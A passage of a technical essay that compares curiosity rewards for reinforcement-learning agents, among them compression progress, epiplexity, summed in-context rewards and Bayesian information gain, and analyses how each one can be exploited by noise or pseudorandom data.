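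Being able to find the seed doesn't necessarily remove the reward, because Schmidhuber's agent is also rewarded for improvements it finds by computing on old data. If its predictor can find a 32-bit seed by searching overnight, the compressed record shrinks and the agent earns reward without making any new observations. A display that kept switching to new 32-bit seeds would then reward the agent indefinitely, if its predictor were strong enough to find them. To prevent this, the old compressor would have to complete the same search before the agent compared it with the new one.

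### Weighting data by importance

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by how important the data are. Progress on knowledge from books or pictures of human faces would count, but progress on a pseudorandom sequence would not. Looks calls this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical, and argues that even music and mathematics interest people because they are grounded in bodily experience.

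The weights would work for D if the designer knew about the display and set its weight to zero. They are harder to set for data that no one has identified in advance. Before the agent reads a key, an encrypted book looks the same as D or C. A rule that gave zero weight to everything random-looking would also remove the reward for decrypting the book. The agent could instead apply the weights after compression, when it knows what the data are, but then something has to judge how important the data are.

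Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, discuss OMNI, a modern version of such a judge. OMNI asks a language model which tasks are worthwhile and new, relying on the human judgements in the model's training text. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but object that it selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what an artificial system with different knowledge can learn from.

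Weights could also move the exploit to more valuable data. Suppose faces count as important and the agent records encrypted copies of face photographs that it already has. When it reads the key, it can replace each encrypted file with the key and a reference to the original photograph. The record shrinks greatly and its content counts as important, but the agent has learned nothing about faces. MIRI calls this general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. After a designer blocks one unwanted behaviour, a more capable agent finds a similar one that the block doesn't cover. Closing this gap would require weights that depend on both what the data show and whether the agent learned anything new from them.

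### Epiplexity: counting structure and leaving out randomness

Instead of judging importance, an agent could count only the part of the data that has structure it can learn. Finzi and colleagues define a measure of this, called epiplexity, for an observer with a given limit on computing time. Among all the programs that run within the limit and assign probabilities to the data, take the one that minimises

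program length + average surprisal of the data

The epiplexity is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average surprisal, which measures how much still looks random to that observer. Compression progress rewards any fall in the sum of the two, while a reward based on epiplexity would depend only on the program length.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographic generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. The observer's best program is very short and treats every symbol as equally likely. Before the agent opens the drawer, D therefore has about as little structure as C, and neither would give the agent more than a few bits of reward.

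The definition also gives a sensible result once the drawer is open, if we treat the seed as one random draw among many. The best program for the seed and the sequence together reads the seed and runs the generator. It is as long as the generator's program, and the 256 bits of the seed count as randomness. An agent rewarded for increases in epiplexity would receive at most about that program's length in bits, and only once. It would receive nothing more for a hundred further displays with the same generator and new seeds, whereas compression progress could give 8,000 bits for each. In this version of the room, epiplexity removes Rayhawk's exploit without requiring a predictor that can search every seed.

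Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not as a curiosity reward, and an agent can't compute it exactly. Their simplest estimate is the area between a model's loss curve (its average surprisal during training) and its final loss. This works when the model trains on samples of the same kind throughout. It would fail badly on D if the agent read the seed partway through. The loss would stay at 8 bits for 1,000 looks and then drop to zero, leaving an area of 8,000 bits. The estimate would count D's apparent randomness as structure and bring back the exploit.

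They also have a more rigorous estimate, which trains a student model on data generated by a teacher model and adds up how far the two models' predictions differ during training. It is harder to compute, though the two estimates usually rank datasets similarly. No published work has tested either estimate as a reward for an agent that can choose when to read a key.

More computing time can reduce epiplexity as well as increase it. Finzi and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the grid exactly, so it needs only the rules. An observer with less time can improve its predictions by learning the patterns that emerge, such as shapes that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. A predictor fast enough to simulate everything would no longer need this knowledge, and the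 agent would have no reason to collect it.

Epiplexity also counts useless structure. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much a model extracts from the data, which isn't guaranteed to help with any particular task. A reward based on epiplexity would remove the exploit based on seeds, though an agent could still exploit useless but learnable variety.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

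With all these measures, the agent can find out how much it has learned only after it has done the computing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an agent needs a forecast of future compression progress before it decides where to direct its effort. They call data with a high forecast "interesting". Learning to make this forecast is difficult because the right answer changes as the agent learns, each training example may require a full training run, and it is hard to tell which observation caused an improvement.

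Their analysis starts with a fixed string of data and asks how short a program can reproduce it within a given running time. As the time limit increases, shorter programs become available, and each drop in length is a breakthrough. The stagnation length is the gap between the last drop and the present limit. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two broad assumptions about which strings are common, the chance of another drop is approximately

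probability of further progress ≈ 2^−(stagnation length)

apart from a correction that grows slowly with the length of the string. They measure the gap in bits of program complexity, so each extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance. The size and number of earlier drops matter much less than how recent the last one was. This differs from some existing methods, which choose tasks by the size of their latest improvement.

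The assumptions still affect how much progress to expect. The length prior makes short strings likely, while the algorithmic prior makes strings with short programs likely. If the shortest known program is 100 bits longer than the present complexity limit, the chance of another drop is about 99 times higher under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times larger. A third assumption, the speed prior, also makes strings that take a long time to compute unlikely. Under that prior, the theory predicts almost no further progress, because any good short program would probably have turned up already.

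The theory converts program complexity into running time with the busy beaver function, the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than anything a computer can calculate, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested whether the pattern also holds at realistic running times. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program:

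| System | How it works | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly removes two letters from the front of a word and adds others at the end | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of on-off cells from each cell's state and its neighbours' | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with very few instructions | About 2.3 billion |

In many cases, several programs with different lengths and running times produced the same output. For each such output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could see when a shorter program became available and how much progress remained. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell as the time since the last breakthrough grew. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

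These experiments show that recent progress predicts further progress on strings produced by small programs, but they don't include an agent that uses the forecast to choose its actions. Such an agent would leave displays C and D after a long period without progress, which is right for C and also for D while the drawer stays shut. But it could also leave B too early if the predictor needs 128 looks before it improves at all.

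Opening the drawer would cause the opposite mistake. The record of D would shrink by 8,000 bits at once, making D the display with the most recent breakthrough just when the agent had nothing left to learn from it. This would waste only a little time if the seed stayed the same. If D kept changing its seed, each reading would restart the clock and keep the forecast high. (Herrmann and Schmidhuber's proofs concern a fixed string, so applying them to an agent that keeps adding data is an extrapolation.)

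Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account of what makes a new object interesting would not exclude the seed either. They say a new object may be random relative to what the agent already has, contain a pattern of its own, or make the agent's existing record easier to describe, and they consider the last case the most interesting. D's seed has no pattern of its own, but it greatly shortens the existing record, so it fits the last case as well as a scientific law does. Unlike Newton's law, which also applies to apples the agent has never seen, D's seed applies only to D.

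## A pretrained predictor that no longer changes

Rewards for learning progress and compression progress take a lot of computation, because the agent has to train its predictor or improve its compressor before it can measure the gain. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a predictor that finishes training before the policy starts. This is the clearest case of a predictor that is stronger than its policy. The theory assumes that the predictor forecasts as well as the evidence allows. In the experiments, the predictor is a transformer with 12 layers, while the policy's main network has two.

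A predictor with frozen weights can still learn in context. A transformer takes everything the agent has seen in the current episode as input, and its forecasts usually improve as this input grows. Tao and Barkeshli's transformers picked up the rule of a new number generator this way after their training was over.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The predictor trains on many episodes of random actions. Each episode takes place in a new environment from some family, and θ stands for whatever differs from one environment to the next, such as a secret code.
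2. The researchers freeze the predictor's weights.
3. The policy acts for one episode in another new environment, and the predictor forecasts each observation from the history so far.
4. A formula turns these forecasts into reward, and only the policy learns from it.

The history is empty at the start of each episode, so the predictor begins with no information about the new θ. The intrinsic reward therefore doesn't fade as the policy trains, and the same sequence of events always produces the same reward.

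The theory assumes that the predictor is exactly Bayesian. Such a predictor averages the forecasts from every possible θ, weighting each forecast by that θ's probability given the history. No other predictor has a lower average surprisal over the family of environments.

### Three rewards from forecasts alone

Ideally, the reward would be the information gain about θ. But the predictor outputs probabilities for observations, not for θ, so Elmoznino and colleagues study three substitutes. The first is the surprisal of an observation under a forecast that uses the whole episode so far.

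Another is the reduction in description length, which compares the probability of an observation before and after the predictor has learned from it:

reward = log p(observation, after learning from it) − log p(observation, before)

The last substitute, the summed reward, asks how much an observation helps with everything that comes later in the episode:

reward = sum over later observations of [log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history without this one)]

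A coin with an unknown bias shows how these measures differ. Suppose every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the first flip comes up heads. The forecast for heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The surprisal is 1 bit, the description-length reward is log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/2), or about 0.415 bits, and the true information gain is about 0.279 bits. If only one more flip follows, the summed reward averages 0.082 bits. This average approaches 0.279 bits as more flips follow.

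### What the rewards measure

For an exactly Bayesian predictor, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that

expected surprisal = information gain + entropy of the observation given θ

The last term is the irreducible noise, which is also the long-run limit of raw prediction error.

The summed reward has a different formula:

expected summed reward = information gain + coupling − remainder

The coupling is how much the observation reveals about the next one to someone who already knows θ. The remainder is how much the observation would still reveal about θ to someone who had seen the rest of the episode.

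The remainder makes the reward too small when the agent never uses what it has learned. In Young's first example, one look at location 1 reveals the hidden bit, so the information gain is 1 bit. If the agent then returns to location 0 and stays there, none of its later forecasts depend on that bit, and the summed reward is zero. The agent would have to look at location 1 again to earn the reward for the first look. In longer episodes that eventually reveal θ, the remainder shrinks to zero.

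The coupling makes the reward too large, and longer episodes don't remove it.

### A television that holds each picture for two frames

Suppose the room with the four displays also contains a television that shows a new random 8-bit picture every two frames. The predictor already has this rule, so it has nothing left to learn about the television, and both the information gain and the remainder are zero.

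When a new picture appears, the predictor gives its first frame a probability of 1/256, so the frame's surprisal is 8 bits. With that frame in the history, the predictor forecasts the second frame with certainty instead of giving it a probability of 1/256. The first frame therefore improves the next forecast by 8 bits, which the agent receives as its summed reward. The second frame earns nothing because it doesn't help predict the next picture.

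The table gives the average reward in bits per frame.

| What the agent watches | Information gain | Surprisal | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display C, new coin flips at every look | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Television, new picture every 2 frames | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Television, new picture every 10 frames | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent that can choose only between C and the two-frame television will watch C if it is rewarded for surprisal, and the television if it is given the summed reward. The summed reward ends the exploit on C, but the policy can move to another source from which it learns just as little. A stronger predictor can't prevent this, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

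The description-length reward would be zero on both, because a predictor with nothing to learn gives the picture the same probability before and after seeing it. But the agent generally can't compute this reward from ordinary forecasts, because it would have to combine what the predictor has learned from the new frame with the situation just before it appeared, and the predictor accepts only histories in their actual order.

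### Looking further ahead

In an older experiment, agents were drawn to something very like the two-frame television. *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) used a single term of the sum as the reward. That term compares two forecasts of the observation H steps ahead, one made with the current observation and one without it. The predictor trained alongside the policy rather than being frozen.

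The agent moved around five rooms in episodes of 400 steps and could see only nearby cells. In one test, a room contained an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. In another, the object drifted one cell in a random direction at every step. Both tests also had an object that stayed still during each episode but moved between episodes, so its position was worth finding. The table shows how many steps the trained agents had each object in view.

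| Reward | Jumping object | Still object, same test | Drifting object | Still object, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 19.1 | 120.9 | 356.1 | 0.0 |
| H = 2 | 7.4 | 154.0 | 350.7 | 0.1 |
| H = 4 | 1.4 | 300.4 | 0.4 | 290.5 |

For comparison, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error watched the jumping object for 158.3 steps and the still one for 0.1. Looking one step ahead largely fixed this, but the agent then spent nearly the whole episode with the drifting object. That object's current position greatly helps predict its next one, but the agent learns nothing lasting from following it.

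Looking four steps ahead solved the problem in this room, because an agent that saw the object one step ago gains little from seeing it now when predicting where it will be in four steps. But looking far ahead worked badly in a maze of six rooms. Azar and colleagues found that agents with H = 1 and H = 2 reached the last room 68% and 82% of the time, while agents with H = 5 and H = 10 never did.

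Elmoznino and colleagues analyse a combination of the two ideas, a summed reward that skips the next few observations and counts only those after the gap. Skipping one frame ends the exploit on the two-frame television, but if each picture stays for ten frames, the gap has to be nine frames. They prove that the expected reward approaches the information gain as first the episode and then the gap becomes infinitely long, provided the environment eventually forgets its past states. They also prove that, for a broad class of such rewards, no fixed gap is enough for every environment. But a longer gap makes it harder for the predictor to average correctly over everything that might have happened during it.

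### Why no finite formula is exact

Other rewards fail too. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities equals the information gain in every environment. The theorem covers environments with some randomness in which one state influences the next.

A small example shows why. A light is on or off, and at each step it switches with probability θ. In one family of environments, θ is always 0.25. In another, it is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. After the first observation, an exact predictor gives a 25% chance of a switch in both families, so any reward based only on the first two observations has the same average in both. But the second observation gives no information about θ in the first family, where θ is already known, and about 0.09 bits in the second, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

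A third observation would tell these two families apart. But for any finite number of observations, there are other pairs of families that produce exactly the same sequences with the same probabilities and still differ in information gain. (Earning the exact information gain wouldn't guarantee the best exploration either, as Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*.)

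### Independent trials

The coupling disappears when the outcome of each action depends only on θ and the action, and not on what happened just before. Many scientific experiments are like this, and the theory of how to choose them goes by the name of Bayesian experimental design. The agent can also compute the description-length reward here. It imagines repeating its last action and reads off the probability of getting the same outcome again. With exact forecasts,

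expected summed reward ≤ information gain ≤ expected description-length reward

The biased coin showed this order, with 0.082, 0.279 and 0.415 bits. The summed reward approaches the information gain as the episode gets longer, even for an early observation. The excess in the description-length reward disappears only as the predictor learns θ, and by then hardly any information is left to gain. This excess has a similar cause to the bias that Graves and colleagues found in one-step progress, since both rewards test the predictor on the observation it has just learned from.

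Elmoznino and colleagues tested the three rewards on three tasks with independent trials. Where they could, they trained policies both with the frozen transformer and with an oracle, a program that calculates the exact Bayesian forecast.

In the first task, the agent had to learn an unknown smooth function over a square by measuring it at points it chose. Each function came from a Gaussian process and had a variance of about 1. A checkerboard of 64 tiles covered the square, and measurements had almost no noise on half of the tiles and a noise variance of 5 on the others. By these figures, a first measurement on a noisy tile gives only about 0.13 bits of information about the function's value there, yet its surprisal is about 1.3 bits higher than on a quiet tile.

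The policy trained on surprisal did significantly worse than choosing points at random. As training went on, its reward rose, but it learned the function less well. This also happened with the oracle, so the transformer's forecasts weren't the cause. Policies trained on the other two rewards did as well as policies trained directly on the evaluation score.

The second task was the code-breaking game Mastermind, with seven pegs in six colours and eight guesses. After each guess, the agent was told how many pegs were right in both colour and position, and how many colours were right regardless of position. Without noise, training on surprisal did nearly as well as training on the task score. This fits the theory, because the code then fully determines the answer to a guess, so the entropy term is zero and surprisal equals information gain.

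Elmoznino and colleagues then made one colour that wasn't in the code "evil" in each episode. Wherever a guess contained that colour, the game replaced it with a random one before answering. A guess full of the evil colour therefore got very unpredictable answers that revealed little about the code. The surprisal reward now did worse than random guessing, while the summed and description-length rewards still worked well.

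In the last task, Alchemy, the agent has five steps to work out hidden rules for how potions transform stones. Without noise, all three rewards worked, though the description-length reward did somewhat worse than the others. When one type of stone produced random results, surprisal again did worse than random choice, and the summed reward gave the best score.

These results support the claim that the summed reward resists independent noise, but the tasks leave out the coupling that makes the two-frame television an exploit. Azar and colleagues' drifting object is the closest measured case to that coupling. Elmoznino and colleagues also had no oracle for the noisy versions of Mastermind and Alchemy, so they scored the policies with the same frozen transformer that had supplied the rewards. A policy that had exploited errors in the transformer might still have scored well.

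### When the policy leaves the training data

The predictor was trained on random actions, but the policy's actions stop being random as it learns. Training shifts the policy toward histories with high reward, which may hardly ever have occurred during pretraining. The predictor has had little training on such histories, so its forecasts there may be far from the exact Bayesian ones.

With surprisal, the agent again earns extra reward equal to the divergence of the predictor's forecast from the exact one. Further training would normally reduce this divergence, but a frozen predictor can improve only within an episode, and only if its pretraining taught it to use the kind of evidence the episode provides. Otherwise, the policy can return to the same poorly predicted situations in every episode and earn the same extra reward.

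The other two rewards subtract one forecast from another, so an error cancels out only if it affects both equally. The summed reward is particularly vulnerable to uneven errors in environments with coupling, because the predictor has to forecast from histories with one observation masked. If a transformer was trained only on complete histories, its forecast from a masked history may be quite different from the correct average over what the missing observation could have been.

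Elmoznino and colleagues call this shift in the data a primary failure mode, but they didn't test it directly. The transformer's forecasts agreed well with the oracle's on random histories. Policies trained with either one performed similarly, which suggests that the shift did little harm in these tasks. But random actions cover a board of 64 tiles quite thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure the transformer's accuracy on the histories that trained policies produced, or restrict its pretraining data to find out when it would fail.

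Other work on transformers suggests that a fixed predictor may fail on patterns missing from its training. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that capable transformers follow the Bayesian forecast within the families of functions they trained on but can depart from it outside them. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that a small transformer never trained on a certain kind of rule behaved like a Bayesian that gives the rule a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

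If pretraining included no rules like the one behind display B, a frozen predictor might treat B's symbols as coin flips forever, even if it had plenty of capacity to learn the rule. B would then be a permanent exploit under the surprisal reward and a blind spot under the summed reward. The same is true for a weak predictor that keeps training, but here the cause would be missing experience.

Theory offers some reassurance. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves that a pretrained transformer can still predict at the best possible rate when the mix of tasks changes by a limited amount. The paper measures this change by chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if the new mix includes tasks that had zero probability in pretraining, so the guarantee doesn't cover those tasks. It also doesn't cover changes in which observations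 a reward-seeking policy collects within a task.

The most direct evidence of a policy steering a large pretrained predictor into bad forecasts comes from Minecraft. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a policy mainly for finding sequences that a video world model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted badly, and penalised it for departing from the behaviour of a second policy that imitates human players. With the weakest penalty tested, the policy learned to thrash the camera about at roughly twice the speed of the other versions. It found none of the 27 new combinations of actions discovered in the experiment.

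This world model kept training at intervals on the sequences that the policy had found, yet its error on the camera-thrashing sequences stayed high. Güzel and colleagues say that these sequences were learnable in principle but used up capacity that the model needed for more useful ones. With stronger penalties, the policy found failures that did improve the model. In one comparison, the model's error in predicting motion was 8.9% lower than that of a model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. Each setting had only one run.

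Continuing to train the predictor may be worthwhile if the policy's reward doesn't shape it. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a policy on the internal features of a pretrained predictor and had it locate hidden sources from noisy measurements. The reward didn't come from the predictor's errors, so the policy couldn't exploit them. The policy did reasonably well with a frozen predictor, but clearly better when the predictor kept training on forecasting in the new task. Performance dropped severely when the updates that improve the policy's reward could also change the predictor.

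### The seed again

An exact Bayesian predictor also has unlimited computing time, so it could work out display D's seed from about the first 32 symbols. If the agent reads the seed in the drawer and then watches D for 1,000 looks, having read it improves only the forecasts of those first symbols. The summed reward for reading the seed is then 256 bits, which equals the information gain.

A real frozen transformer can't recover the seed from the symbols. If it can run the generator once it has the seed, reading the seed improves each of the 1,000 forecasts by 8 bits, for a summed reward of 8,000 bits. Compression progress gives the same amount, but only if the agent opens the drawer containing the seed after seeing the symbols. To earn the summed reward, the agent has to open the drawer first, and it earns more the longer it then watches a display it can already predict.

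## What an ideal Bayesian learner would still choose

A frozen transformer's forecasts are only close to the exact Bayesian ones, so when its policy goes wrong, the cause could be either the forecasts or the reward. We can separate these causes by assuming that the predictor is an ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited computing time and that the policy always finds the plan that earns the most reward. No stronger predictor is possible, so any remaining exploit comes from the reward itself.

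The ideal learner starts with a list of possible worlds, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions, and a prior that gives each world a probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

### Information gain in numbers

The information gain from an observation is

information gain = entropy of the beliefs before − entropy of the beliefs after

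Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the learner thinks these are equally likely. Its beliefs have 1 bit of entropy. A flip comes up tails with probability 1/4. Tails proves that the coin is fair, so the learner gains the full bit. Heads comes up with probability 3/4 and raises the probability that the coin is two-headed to 2/3. This leaves 0.918 bits of entropy, so the learner gains only 0.082 bits. On average, it gains 0.311 bits per flip.

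As in the previous section, this equals the expected surprisal minus the average noise. The expected surprisal is 0.811 bits, and the noise averages 0.5 bits because the fair coin has 1 bit and the two-headed coin has none.

A single observation can have a negative gain. If the learner is 90% sure that the coin is fair, seeing heads makes it less sure, and the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.215 bits. Some definitions avoid this by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, which is never negative and has the same average.

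The table applies this to the four displays and gives totals over 1,000 looks. The ideal learner knows how each display works in general, but doesn't know A's symbol, the numbers in B's rule or D's seed.

| Display | Total surprisal (bits) | Total information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | 8 | 8 |
| B (hidden rule) | At most 48 | At most 48 |
| C (coin flips) | 8,000 | 0 |
| D (pseudorandom) | About 256 | About 256 |

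For a learner with unlimited computing time, D is just another display with a rule to learn. C is the only display on which the two rewards differ.

The expected total information gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so an agent whose prior has finite entropy can't collect this reward forever. But if a display keeps switching to new, unrelated rules, the entropy has no limit, and the agent can keep earning reward for learning useless rules.

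### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

In 2011, Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher or outside reward, because its goal is simply to explore its whole world. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three versions, which differ only in how they reward an observation e:

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
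| Square | −ξ(e) |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) |
| Kullback–Leibler | Information gain |

Here ξ(e) is the probability that the learner's Bayesian forecast gives to e. It can be low because the learner doesn't know which world it is in, or because the worlds themselves are random. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. If one always shows a 1 and the other always shows a 0, the forecast for a 1 is 1/2, and seeing it reveals which world is real. If both worlds flip a fair coin, the forecast is also 1/2, but the result doesn't help the learner tell them apart. The Shannon agent's reward is 1 bit in both cases and the Square agent's is −1/2, so both agents are drawn to noise. The Kullback–Leibler agent isn't, because its reward is 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second.

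*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent when every environment the agent considers possible is deterministic. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally, each by its own measure, in every deterministic computable environment.

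Because of this equivalence, information gain ignores noise only if the learner's list includes worlds in which the noise is random. Suppose the list contains only deterministic worlds, one for each possible sequence of the next 1,000 coin flips. Each flip then rules out half of the remaining worlds and provides one full bit of information, so the agent has as much reason to watch coin flips as if its reward were surprisal.

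In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) apply the Kullback–Leibler agent to a list of all computable environments, including random ones, with a prior that favours simple programs. They prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it can't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

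Aslanides and colleagues ran all three agents in a 10 by 10 maze where one tile gave a reward with probability 0.75. In one condition, the agents were given everything about the maze except this tile's location. Once they found it, there was nothing left to learn, and its rewards were the only remaining randomness. The Square and Shannon agents stayed there, while the Kullback–Leibler agent wandered at random and explored slightly more. In the other condition, the agents also had to learn the layout, and the Kullback–Leibler agent did much better than the others. In one run, it found the reward tile early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

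All three agents explored more when they started with less knowledge. A predictor that is stronger because it is better informed leaves less information to gain, which can remove both the exploits and the reason to explore.

### A bonus that fades with familiarity

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a reward for information gain fades as the agent learns. In its setting, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. If the prior gives enough weight to functions near the true one, and data can distinguish it from the alternatives, the information gained from another observation tends to zero. The agent's total reward then approaches the task reward, so in the long run the bonus no longer distorts its behavior.

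For one family of priors, they give a rate. With n observations, the gain shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the true function is. With d = 2 and α = 2, halving this quantity takes 8 times as much data. With d = 10, it takes 128 times as much. The rate describes data that the agent gathers passively, and choosing observations well can sometimes improve on it.

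They tested the idea on a version of MountainCar with noise added to the car's movement, estimating information gain from an ensemble. While an agent acted at random, the estimated gain fell towards zero, but the prediction error and the entropy of the forecasts levelled off well above zero. They then let agents use the learned model to plan up to 100 steps ahead. When the noise was the same everywhere, agents reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs with information gain as the bonus, and in 10 of 20 with entropy. When the noise varied from place to place, they reached it in 18 runs with information gain and 8 with entropy.

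Even a good curiosity reward can be of little use to a weak policy. When Caron and colleagues added the same bonuses to a policy that learned only from steps it had already taken, neither bonus got it to the goal in the version with constant noise.

### The alarm machine

When the reward fades, the agent no longer gets it for observing noise, but the agent may still have missed something better. The guarantee from Orseau and colleagues covers what could happen next from the agent's current situation, but not opportunities the agent has already given up.

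Viteri and colleagues study such opportunities with an invented machine. Its alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

- Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display stays off.
- Playing keeps the display on. It responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule that the agent already knows.

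Steps on the display alternate with steps on which the agent can hear whether the alarm rings, and it can hear the alarm in both modes. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

The display is much like display C, because there is nothing left to learn from it. Inspecting looks like the better choice, but saying why requires a measure of exploration that doesn't depend on any of the rewards. Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history from one policy can stand in for the history from another:

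1. Run policy X in one of the possible worlds for as long as necessary, and record what happens.
2. Give the record to a procedure that may use random numbers but doesn't know which world it came from.
3. Compare the procedure's output with the histories that policy Y would have produced from the start in the same world.

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event, under the best procedure in the least favourable world. If the error can be made as small as desired for every fixed length of Y's history, X is at least as good an explorer as Y. X is strictly better if Y's history can't also stand in for X's.

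An inspecting agent's history passes the test against every other policy, because the procedure can copy the alarm observations and generate the display's output from the known rule. A playing agent's history fails the test against an inspecting policy, because however long the agent has heard nothing, the alarm might still ring later or might never ring. The procedure therefore has to guess what inspecting would have revealed, and in the least favourable world this guess is wrong at least half the time. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and nothing the agent does later can reduce it.

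The test is severe because it uses the least favourable world. After ten silent opportunities, the chance that the alarm will still ring is about 0.1% under the prior, so an agent that trusts its prior would lose little by giving up the inspection. The permanent error of 1/2 comes from worlds in which the alarm rings later than any given waiting time, and those worlds are very unlikely under the prior.

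### Why the agent chooses to play

With surprisal as the reward, the agent never inspects, whatever its discount factor. The first observation has 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. For an inspecting agent, one bit is about the alarm and the other comes from a random colour, while for a playing agent both are random. After that, the playing agent earns another bit at every display step, while the inspecting agent earns nothing at those steps. The Square agent's reward leads to the same choice. Both calculations use exact Bayesian forecasts, so a stronger predictor couldn't change the result.

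Viteri and colleagues also test a count bonus, which gives a reward of 1/√(n + 1) for an observation seen n times before. An inspecting agent sees almost only zeros, so its bonus shrinks faster than that of a playing agent, whose observations are spread over more values. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent can collect a total bonus of at most about 20.6, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons collects at least 25.2. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection.

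Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what it observes later. When the display is active, the agent's choice of button sets the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence. When the display is off, it has none. The agent therefore acts to keep control of the display, even though it already knows exactly what the buttons do.

Rewards for varied behaviour or varied states have the same weakness. In one three-state example, a test reveals a hidden bit by moving the agent to one of two end states, while a random action moves it to either with equal probability. An agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits always chooses the random action, because this spreads its visits evenly. In other small examples, an agent rewarded for the variety of its actions and their outcomes reads the hidden bit only a third of the time, and one rewarded for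 developing distinguishable skills reads it at most half the time.

Information gain does better, because the agent inspects for every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. But if the agent counts all future reward equally over unlimited time, it has no reason to inspect. A playing agent's uncertainty also shrinks to zero eventually, so every policy earns an average total of 2 bits, the full entropy of the prior.

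### Three bits in stages or four at once

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other ways to reward a change in beliefs. Like information gain, all three are calculated from each world's probability before and after an observation. Brier gain adds up the squared changes in these probabilities, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities' square roots. When the agent discounts future reward, all three give it a reason to inspect the alarm.

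They differ in an example with 16 equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four hidden bits. The agent makes a permanent choice between seeing all four bits at once and seeing three of them one after another, never learning the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted rewards.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
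| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

With the Hellinger or absolute reward, the agent settles for three bits. This remains true for every discount factor of 0.9 or more.

Under the absolute reward, the first bit earns 1, because it lowers the probabilities of eight worlds by 1/16 each and raises those of the other eight by the same amount. Each later bit again moves half of the probability from the ruled-out worlds to the rest, so three bits earn 3. When all four bits arrive at once, the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by 15/16 in total, which earns only 1.875. Three separate bits earn more than four at once because the reward measures the length of the path that the beliefs take, and taking more steps makes the path longer.

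Information gain and Brier gain avoid this because, on average, each equals the change in a single score of how concentrated the beliefs are. When the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last beliefs.

This failure occurs even with no noise, no forecasting errors and only a finite number of worlds. Each observation in the staged option teaches the agent something true, so the failure isn't strictly an exploit. But the agent gives up a bit of knowledge to collect its reward in instalments.

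### Two buttons and a compressor

Compression progress also seems to be a change in a single score, but Viteri and colleagues find a case in which it can fail even with unlimited computing time. In their example, a machine has two buttons. On the first press, one reveals a hidden bit about the world, and the other returns an unrelated random bit. Every later observation repeats the first, whichever button the agent presses.

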